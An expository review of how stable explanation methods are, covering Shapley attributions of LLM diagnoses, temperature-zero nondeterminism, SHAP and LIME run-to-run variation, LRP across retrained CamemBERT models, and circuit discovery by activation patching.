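Naudot and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example. They give gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, a list of a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. They ask once with the full list to get a reference answer, then ask again with each coalition of symptoms. The method leaves the other symptoms off the list, whereas SHAP would fill them in from background data. Because the formula requires a number and the answers are text, they use an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors, to compare each answer with the reference. The payoff is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and falls as the answer becomes less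 similar to the reference.

Here are invented payoffs for a patient with three symptoms.

| Symptoms in the prompt | Payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Fever | 0.40 |
| Cough | 0.30 |
| Rash | 0.50 |
| Fever, cough | 0.50 |
| Fever, rash | 0.90 |
| Cough, rash | 0.60 |
| All three | 1.00 |

Adding fever raises the payoff by 0.30 when the list is empty, 0.20 when it contains only cough, 0.40 when it contains only rash, and 0.40 when it contains both. Its Shapley value is 0.30/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.13 for cough and 0.43 for rash. Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.90, which is the payoff with all symptoms minus the payoff with none. Game theorists call this property efficiency. It is much of the reason for preferring Shapley values to simpler scores, because the attributions account for the whole effect.

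### Why the attributions stop adding up

Efficiency holds because the payoff of every coalition except the empty one and the full one cancels when the three attributions are added. For example, the payoff for fever alone has a weight of +1/3 in fever's attribution and −1/6 in each of cough's and rash's, and these weights sum to zero.

The payoffs cancel only if the program uses the same number each time. If it queries the model again each time it needs the payoff for fever alone, the three answers might score 0.40, 0.46 and 0.37. Their contribution to the total would be 0.40/3 − 0.46/6 − 0.37/6 = −0.005 instead of zero. Each of the other five intermediate coalitions also leaves a remainder, so the attributions add up to the total effect only by chance. Naudot and colleagues prove that redrawing the answers does not guarantee efficiency.

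Their remedy is to store each coalition's payoff the first time the program computes it and reuse that value afterwards. Every intermediate payoff then cancels exactly, at any temperature. Caching also reduces the number of model calls for n symptoms from n × 2^n to 2^n. For three symptoms, the number falls from 24 to 8, and for ten, from 10,240 to 1,024.

Shapley values have two other standard properties, and Naudot and colleagues show that both hold when answers are redrawn. Features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores, and a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero. But these guarantees apply to the measured payoffs. Even if the cough has no influence on the model, its answers to "fever" and "fever, cough" are two separate draws and will usually differ a little. Caching doesn't help, because the two coalitions have separate entries. The cough therefore gets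 a small positive or negative score that changes from run to run.

### How much one attribution varies between runs

The size of this variation is easy to derive under simple assumptions. Let every payoff be its expected value plus independent noise with variance s². Fever's attribution uses each of the eight payoffs once, four with a plus sign and four with a minus sign. The variance of a weighted sum of independent terms is the sum of the squared weights times s², so

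Var(φ) = 2 × (1/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/9) × s² = 5/9 s² ≈ 0.56 s²

Caching within a run does not change this, because no coalition appears twice in the same attribution. The cache matters only for quantities that combine several attributions.

| Variance between runs, in units of s² | Redrawn | Cached within each run |
|---|---|---|
| One attribution | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sum of all three | 1.67 | 2.00 |
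| Difference between two | 1.11 | 1.00 |

With caching, the attributions sum to that run's full payoff minus its empty payoff. Both payoffs have noise variance s², so the total varies slightly more between runs than it does with redrawing, even though it is consistent within each run. The difference between two attributions becomes slightly more stable because they share some of the noise.

If s is 0.1, each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.075. The CV is then 17% for rash, 22% for fever and 56% for cough. Rash leads fever by 0.10, which is one standard deviation of the difference with caching. If the noise is normally distributed, fever would overtake rash in about 16% of runs, and two runs would disagree about which matters more 27% of the time. The attributions would still add up correctly in every run, so checking their sum would not reveal this instability.

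For n features the variance is

Var(φ) = (2s² / n²) × Σ_k 1 / C(n − 1, k)

where k goes from 0 to n − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from the other n − 1. Ten features give 0.046 s², which looks like a large improvement. But ten features also share the total effect that three shared before, so the average attribution shrinks as well. For a feature with an average share, the CV is about 2.2 times s divided by the total effect in both cases.

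The independence assumption is not quite right for this method, because every payoff in a run depends on the same randomly drawn reference answer. An unusual reference will probably lower some payoffs more than others, which adds variation that the formula leaves out. If it lowered all payoffs equally, the shift would cancel, since attributions use only differences between payoffs.

Averaging m answers per coalition divides s² by m. Naudot and colleagues recommend this for stability but note that it does not restore efficiency if the program redraws the averages. Storing and reusing each average gives both stability and efficiency, so there seems to be little reason to redraw. For three symptoms, the redrawing method makes 24 calls, which is enough to store an average of three answers for each coalition. The variance of one attribution would then fall to 0.19 s², and the attributions would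 add up.

If the cache persists between runs, the second run looks up every payoff and reproduces the first run's attributions exactly, with a CV of zero and a rank correlation of 1 at any temperature. This is true by construction, even if the stored answers were unusual. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in actual use.

### What the diagnosis experiments measured

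Naudot and colleagues tested their methods on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms at a temperature of 0.2 with no fixed seed, and again at a temperature of 0 with the seed set to 42. They treated the redrawn Shapley value as the gold standard and compared it with three methods that need fewer model calls. For ten symptoms, the gold standard needs 10,240 calls and the cached version needs 1,024. Leave-one-out, which scores a symptom by how far the payoff drops when only that symptom is missing, needs 11. The sliding window, which computes Shapley values within groups of three neighbouring symptoms while keeping all the others in the prompt, needs about 64.

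Agreement was measured as the cosine between two attribution vectors. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached version's agreement with the gold standard varied least, the sliding window's varied more, and leave-one-out's varied most, fluctuating notably. Running time, averaged over two runs for each number of symptoms, grew exponentially with that number for both full Shapley methods and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the sliding window.

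The gold standard also varies from run to run. Redrawn and cached attributions have the same expected value and, by the derivation above, the same variance, so comparing them is much like comparing two runs of one method. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to testing reliability. Interpreting the other two results also requires knowing how well two redrawn runs agree, since no approximation can be expected to match the gold standard more closely than that.

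The cosine can also be high when most attributions are positive, even if two runs rank the tokens differently. If a second run swapped the values of fever and rash, giving 0.43, 0.13 and 0.33, the cosine with the original would still be 0.97.

### Scoring a fixed answer

Researchers can also compute attributions without sampling answers. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the documentation of an open-source interpretability library, describes attributions to the log-probability of a target text. A researcher could fix the answer "measles", run the model with and without "fever" in the prompt, and record how the probability of "measles" changes. These probabilities have no sampling noise because the model draws no tokens. However, the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities, and the result explains an answer that the model might rarely give.

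Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also score input tokens against a given target, the next token of the text. Their score for token i is

Attr(i) = M_i × (0.5 S_i + 0.5 I_i)

M_i measures how much information flows from token i to the target through the model's attention layers. S_i uses second derivatives to measure how sharply the target's log-probability curves as token i's embedding changes. I_i measures how far the predicted probabilities move when token i is masked.

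They then tested whether decoding settings, which control how a model turns probabilities into text, affect attribution quality. They combined three temperatures (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9), three top-p cutoffs, three top-k cutoffs (which limit sampling to the k most likely tokens) and two repetition penalties (which make tokens already in the text less likely). They ran each of the 54 combinations with three seeds and reported the largest relative change in three quality measures for HETA and nine other methods.

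| Model | HETA | Nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.7–0.9% | 2.1–4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.6–0.8% | 2.1–3.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.8–0.9% | 2.6–4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8–0.9% | 2.8–5.2% |

All of these figures describe aggregate quality, not the scores of individual tokens. Two of the measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, perturb the input according to the attributions and record how much the model's output probabilities shift. The third, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), uses paragraphs in which one part contains the answer to a question and the other is irrelevant. It adds up the attribution on the relevant part and subtracts the attribution on the irrelevant part. If the relevant tokens "leaves" and "chloroplasts" scored 0.4 and 0.2 at one temperature and swapped scores at another, DSA would not change. Pramanik and colleagues measure the spread of individual token scores when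 they add noise to the input, but not across decoding settings.

Relative change is a questionable measure for the same reason that the CV is unsuitable for signed scores. On one benchmark with GPT-J, HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3 and ReAgent, a rival method, has 1.68. If the reported changes of 0.8% for HETA and 2.4% for ReAgent apply to these values, HETA moved by 0.08 and ReAgent by only 0.04. Soft-NS can also be negative, and it is close to zero for some methods. The method fAML, for example, averages −0.07 over three benchmarks with GPT-J, so its reported 3.1% would be a change of about 0.002. Pramanik and colleagues say only that the standard deviation over three runs stays below 0.06, a bound far too loose to confirm a change that small.

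HETA's scores are never negative, and Pramanik and colleagues normalise them to sum to one, so DSA should lie between −1 and 1. But they report DSA values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so the reported values must be on some other scale.

The HETA paper credits the method's stability to its design, arguing that HETA scores shifts in whole probability distributions, whereas rival methods depend more on sampled outputs. A smaller test across greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling offers some support, with an average change of 0.8% for the full method and between 1.6% and 2.1% with any one component removed. But the explanation does not fit all the rivals. Attention rollout traces attention weights through the layers and uses no sampled output, so it gives the same scores at every temperature when the text and target are fixed. Its results still changed by 2.1% to 4.0% in the main sweep. Decoding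 must have affected either the texts and targets or the quality measures themselves, and the published results do not show which.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. There is no random draw, so repeated runs should give identical answers and s should be zero, but in practice the answers often differ.

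Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote the same text in all ten runs for 46% of the questions in a navigation task, and chose the same option for 99.6%. In college mathematics, it never wrote the same text in all ten runs, and it chose the same option for only half of the questions. Longer answers were less stable, and accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

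Atil and colleagues did not control the servers that ran those models. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic, which suggests that the variation comes largely from how providers serve the models.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format that can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

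Such errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each, and all the text after it could differ too.

Yuan and colleagues compared 12 configurations that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size, the number of requests processed together. In BF16, the text generated by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model diverged across configurations on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32.

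This explains why different hardware gives different answers, but not why one server gives different answers to identical requests. Yuan and colleagues attribute that to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, while Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes it to batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. A different batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Thread order is a less likely cause because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives the same bits every time, and the operations a language model normally needs to produce text do not depend on which thread finishes first. The two accounts agree on the role of rounding, but the batch explanation fits the evidence better, since Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware between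 runs.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new software took 42 to 55 seconds for a job that took the original software 26 seconds.

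In November 2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models* reported a similar case. Under greedy decoding, a Qwen model's answer to one prompt changed from token 58 onward when the batch held eight copies of the prompt, but not when it held 32 or 128.

Fixing the seed does not solve this, because a seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Rounding still matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it shifts the token probabilities, so it can also affect sampled text.

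The temperature-zero condition in the diagnosis experiments therefore reduced the payoff noise but probably did not eliminate it, since the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Naudot and colleagues put "deterministic" in quotation marks when they describe this condition. Short diagnoses should repeat more often than long essays, but the remaining noise consists of rare jumps that a small test can easily miss. If the model took a different path in 8 of 1,000 answers, as at the Feynman model's first split, ten repetitions of one prompt would all agree 92% of the time. A single cached run with ten symptoms makes 1,024 calls, so at the same rate about eight of its payoffs would come from the rarer answer.

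## SHAP explanations repeated with new random seeds

Attributions varied in the diagnosis experiments because the model's answers did, but they can also vary when the answer stays the same. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on one application from a German credit data set. The trained model gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk every time, but no two runs agreed on the three most important features.

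| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues call this explanation multiplicity: one method, applied repeatedly to the same case, gives substantially different explanations.

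### Background samples and the two seeds

SHAP computes the value of a coalition by filling in the missing features from K background rows of the training data and averaging the model's K predictions. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 across rows, the average has a standard error of 0.03 for 100 rows and 0.042 for 50. Some of this error cancels because each attribution subtracts values computed from the same rows. But the applicant's largest median attribution is only 0.055, so even a modest remaining error can change how the features rank.

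The second random step is the choice of coalitions. Sixteen features form 65,536 coalitions, but Hwang and colleagues limited Kernel SHAP, which they used for most of their results, to at most 1,024. With ten features or fewer, 1,024 is enough to include every coalition.

The separate model and explainer seeds allow two kinds of rerun. Training five models and explaining each with the same explainer setting shows how much retraining changes the explanations, while explaining one model with five backgrounds shows how much the explainer changes them. The separation is imperfect for the German data because the explainer seed did not control the choice of coalitions there.

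Hwang and colleagues posted the first version of the study in January 2026. It covered three tabular data sets, backgrounds of 50 or 100 rows, and six model classes: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), a plain neural network, FT-Transformer (a neural network that applies attention to tables) and TabPFN (a pre-trained model for tables). The figures here come from a later revision, which drops TabPFN, adds the Give Me Some Credit data set and uses 100 background rows in its main comparisons.

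| Data set | What the model predicts | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 16 | 988 |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 8 | 392 |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 8 | 45,960 |
| Give Me Some Credit (added later) | Serious delinquency within two years | 10 | 45,000 |

### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, which squares the difference between each feature's two attributions, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It measures changes in the size of the attributions, not their order. The top-k Jaccard distance, 1 − J, shows whether both explanations have the same top k features, but not whether those features are in the same order.

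Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares whole rankings and gives the top more weight. Let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ features that both lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step down the list. For d features it is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_ℓ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ + p^d

where ℓ runs from 1 to d. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d and report 1 − RBO, so that zero means identical rankings. With four features, swapping the first two gives a distance of 0.25, and swapping the last two gives 0.05. Spearman's rho is 0.8 in both cases.

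Suppose four features A, B, C and D have attributions of 0.400, 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 in one run, and 0.400, 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101 in the next. The Euclidean distance is 0.003, less than 1% of the length of either vector. But B, C and D have reversed order, so D has replaced B in the top three. The top-three Jaccard distance is 0.5, 1 − RBO is 0.14 and rho is only 0.2. If each attribution has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, B, C and D are in the right order in only about 54% of runs.

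### Random baselines

Whether a disagreement of 0.4 is large depends on the measure and the number of features. For the top three of eight features, the chance level is a Jaccard distance of 0.74, so 0.4 is about half that. With four features, completely reversing a ranking gives a 1 − RBO of 0.48, so 0.4 is close to the maximum.

Hwang and colleagues therefore compare SHAP's disagreement with that of artificial explanations from two random models. For Euclidean distance, they use a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total T at random among the features. On average, a share ρ goes to a leading group of r features, and a concentration parameter κ controls how closely each draw follows that pattern. The expected squared distance between two draws is

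2T² / (κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r))

They set T to 0.4 and r to a third of the number of features, rounded down, and vary ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15. The threshold, which is the square root of the lowest result, is 0.116 for eight features and 0.132 for sixteen.

For rankings, Hwang and colleagues use the Mallows model, which perturbs a central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^m, where m is the number of pairs that it orders differently from the centre. At q = 0 every draw equals the centre, and as q approaches 1 all orders become equally likely. They simulate 20,000 pairs of rankings at each of q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and use the lowest of the three average distances as the threshold. For the top-three Jaccard distance in the German data, the threshold is 0.298.

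By these standards, SHAP explanations look stable in size but not in rank. In the main comparisons, the share of pairs of runs above the Euclidean threshold rounds to 0% for every data set and model, which Hwang and colleagues describe as an illusion of stability. For FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds, the share above the top-three threshold is 24% on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

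The thresholds make a real contrast look larger than it is. A top-three Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so any change in which features make the top three exceeds the threshold of 0.298. The Euclidean threshold of 0.132 is far more lenient. Even if all six attributions in the applicant's table had moved across their full ranges between the same two runs, those features would contribute a distance of only 0.138.

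Two draws from the Mallows model also have different top threes more often than two SHAP runs usually do. At q = 0.3, the mildest version of the baseline, the draws differ about 57% of the time, which is more than any of FT-Transformer's four rates. So the 49% rate on Give Me Some Credit shows that the top three often changes, but not that it changes more often than in this baseline. The choice of q is also somewhat circular, because Hwang and colleagues picked values around 0.4 to match the variability they had observed. They present the thresholds as benchmarks, not significance tests.

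A fairer comparison uses the whole baseline distribution. For each person, Hwang and colleagues average the Kendall distance (the number of feature pairs in opposite orders) over the ten pairs of runs. They then calculate how often five random rankings disagree at least as much. For the applicant in the table, this happens 0.2% of the time, so that explanation is exceptionally unstable. For the median person in the German data, it happens 68% of the time, and three features reach the top three in at least four of the five runs.

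### Which seed mattered more

Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than resampling the background did on the two small data sets, German Credit and Diabetes, though not for every model class. Resampling the background had the larger effect on the two large data sets, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because models trained on little data differ more from one another.

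The background samples may explain part of the pattern. The Diabetes training set has 313 rows, so two random samples of 100 share about 32 rows on average, and the standard error is about a sixth smaller than it would be with unlimited rows. Samples from the 36,000 training rows of Give Me Some Credit hardly overlap. Two small and two large data sets are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

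A better explainer can reduce instability that comes from the explainer itself, but it cannot remove disagreement among five different models. The explainer was the problem on Give Me Some Credit, where the top feature in FT-Transformer's explanations differed in 43% of pairs of runs with random backgrounds. CTE, which picks 100 rows to represent the whole training set, lowered this to 32%. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the highest average attribution ranked first in 96–97% of runs with either method.

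Increasing the background size, up to 1,600 rows, did not always reduce disagreement between runs about the top three features. Using 100 K-Means cluster centres as the background instead made runs agree much more, but on explanations that differed from those computed with the full training set. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-data result in 89% of K-Means explanations, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

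### Confident predictions

Explanations can be unstable even for confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but some confident ones reached or exceeded the ranking baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several model classes.

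Confident predictions can have unstable SHAP rankings because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In Give Me Some Credit, only 6.7% of borrowers became seriously delinquent. If the average prediction is 7%, a predicted risk of 3% is confident, but the SHAP values of the ten features sum to only −0.04. Many of those values are then bound to be nearly equal in size, and a little noise can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues also suggest small attributions as a likely explanation, but they did not test it directly.

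### Near-ties

The reordering of 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 may not be a fault of the explanation. If those are the exact Shapley values, both runs in the example describe the model almost perfectly. The ranked list creates the problem by turning a difference of 0.001 into a difference of one rank.

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, distinguish tied items that really share a rank from tied items whose order the data are too coarse or noisy to reveal. If B, C and D really share a rank, the two runs have an RBO of 1. If their order is unknown, averaging RBO over all possible orders gives 0.91. Using the noisy orders as observed gives 0.86. They advise against breaking ties at random, which adds noise, or by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, which makes lists look more alike than they are.

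The counterargument is that people act on the list, so instability has consequences even if every attribution is accurate to the third decimal. A lender who gives three reasons for a refusal has to leave out the fourth, and an applicant who hears "savings" will do something different from one who hears "credit history". This seems a good reason to change what people are shown, but a weaker reason to call the attributions themselves unreliable. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of each attribution and how often it reaches the top three.

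Near-ties do not explain all of the disagreement, however. The attribution for the German applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, so at least one run had a large error. Hwang and colleagues did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual explanations, so it is unknown how much of the overall disagreement comes from near-ties.

A significance test could settle this case by case. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) estimate the sampling variance of each score and test whether the top feature scores significantly higher than every feature below it. If it does, they test the second feature, and so on until a test fails. They treat only the ranks above that point as established. In the example, A would pass easily and B would not.

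They also developed algorithms that keep sampling until the top K features are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds would produce too many false positives, so one of the algorithms uses a sequential test that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

The number of samples needed to resolve a near-tie grows with the inverse square of the gap. With noise of 0.001, averaging eight runs puts B, C and D in the right order about 95% of the time. If the gaps were 0.0001, it would take about 800 runs, and no number of runs would resolve an exact tie. For near-ties, accepting any feature within a small margin of the true top K looks like an advantage, although Goldwasser and Hooker criticise a rival algorithm for doing this.

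### Earlier work on LIME

Researchers had found the same problem in LIME, another popular explanation method. LIME generates random points, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to points near the input being explained. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, so the explanation changes when LIME generates new points.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single inputs and counted how often each feature reached the top three. For one document in a task that classified posts as electronics or cryptography, LIME picked the same three relevant words every time. On artificial data with known answers, the selected features varied between runs. In some regions of that data, LIME also favoured features that mattered elsewhere over those that mattered locally.

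*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) turns such counts into two indices, each from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If each run selects seven features and two runs share six, that pair scores 86. The Coefficients Stability Index is the percentage of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals around each coefficient overlap.

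The second index readily counts coefficients as stable. If two coefficients have the same true value and equal standard errors, their intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, not the 5% that Visani and colleagues suggest. Wide intervals also overlap easily, so with a standard error of 0.05, coefficients of 0.00 and 0.10 count as stable. A high value therefore means that runs differ no more than their estimated noise predicts, and that noise can be large.

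Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model trained on Italian loan data, with ten LIME runs per setting. They blamed the unstable results on poor choices of how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance and how strongly it shrinks the coefficients. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, looks for the most stable setting at which the linear model still fits well. S-LIME, a variant by other researchers, estimates how many sample points a stable explanation needs, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

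### Retrained language models

Retraining can change explanations of text models even more than those of tabular models. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT (110 million parameters) 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, using the same 8,000 articles and changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They then kept sets of 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, so accuracy gave no clear reason to prefer one model's explanation over another's.

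Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network and gives every word a relevance score. LRP draws no random samples, so the differences in scores come from the models. For two short news texts that the models classified alike, they correlated one half of the explanations with the other half and repeated this for 10,000 different pairings. Among the 100 most accurate models, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 for the first text (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) and 0.42 for the second (0.35 to 0.49). Using all 200 models gave almost the same results.

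Three of the models classified one text correctly, but their explanations differed. Two emphasized punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third emphasized political actors, such as "government" and "European Union". A person who saw only one of these explanations would form an idea of how the classifier works that depended heavily on which one it was.

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 19 linguistic features, including the numbers of adjectives and question marks. Its training always ends at the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

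Retrained models may really rely on different words, so low agreement between them does not by itself count against LRP. If they do, it would be a mistake to treat one model's explanation as true of every model trained the same way. A single seed controlled the starting weights of the classification layers, the order of the training texts and dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that anyone trying to reproduce a training run control and record these sources of randomness separately.

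In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) later compared fully retrained models with models in which they froze CamemBERT's existing layers and trained only the final classifier. When they kept the seven most relevant words in each explanation of a 51-word text, the explanations from the 100 frozen models included only 10 different words in total, while those from the fully retrained models included most of the words in the text. Much of the variation therefore seems to arise when training changes the language model's own layers.

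The study measured stability by correlating each explanation with the average of the others, which is quicker than comparing every pair but gives higher numbers. If explanations consist of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and any two correlate at r, each correlates with the average of many others at about √r. By this measure, the pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 from the earlier study would become roughly 0.39 and 0.65.

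## Circuit scores across prompts and rewordings

Circuits can change even when the model stays the same, whereas CamemBERT's explanations changed because retraining changed the model. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for a task, they often got a noticeably different circuit. Some of this variation is measurement noise, but some seems to be real, because a model may use different connections for different wordings of the same task.

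### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Circuit scores come from activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome". A researcher runs the model once on each prompt and stores its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on one of the prompts again, overwriting part of its activity with the value stored from the other.

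The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before the software turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt. If overwriting one connection with its value from the Colosseum run lowers it to 2.5, that connection scores −1.5.

Most current language models consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so almost every component has a connection, or edge, to every later one. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 edges to test.

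Patching corrupted activity into a clean run shows whether a component is necessary, while patching clean activity into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the answer (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). If two attention heads can each supply "Paris", removing either one changes little, but restoring either one may be enough. Méloux and colleagues test for necessity.

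The score also depends on which corrupted prompt the researcher chooses. If the corrupted prompt were "The Louvre is in", the answer would still be "Paris", and edges that carry information about the city would score close to zero however much the model relies on them.

### From edge scores to a circuit

To get a circuit for a whole task, researchers average each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages. They then remove any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output. Suppose four edges average 1.50, 0.62, −0.60 and 0.02, and the researcher keeps two. The edge at −0.60 is dropped, although it matters about as much as the edge at 0.62.

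Exact patching is slow because the computation grows with the number of prompts times the number of components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). According to Méloux and colleagues, it takes two model runs for each edge on each prompt pair. For GPT-2 small and 100 pairs, that is about 6.5 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against a slower search method, estimates all the scores for a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its estimate for an edge with activity a is

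EAP = (a_corrupted − a_clean) × gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the output changes as a changes slightly. This works if the output responds to the edge in a straight line. Suppose instead that the logit difference rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

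EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example, if a falls steadily from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct score of −1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared the two methods on circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. EAP-IG recovered the circuits' edges about as well as EAP on one task and better on another.

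### One hundred bootstrap data sets

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and on the version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. They used three standard tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary".
- Subject–verb agreement (SVA): choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun.
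- Greater-Than: complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45.

They then changed the data by bootstrapping, by generating new data sets for the same task, and by paraphrasing the prompts. They did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, which are very simple. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
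|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Published mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

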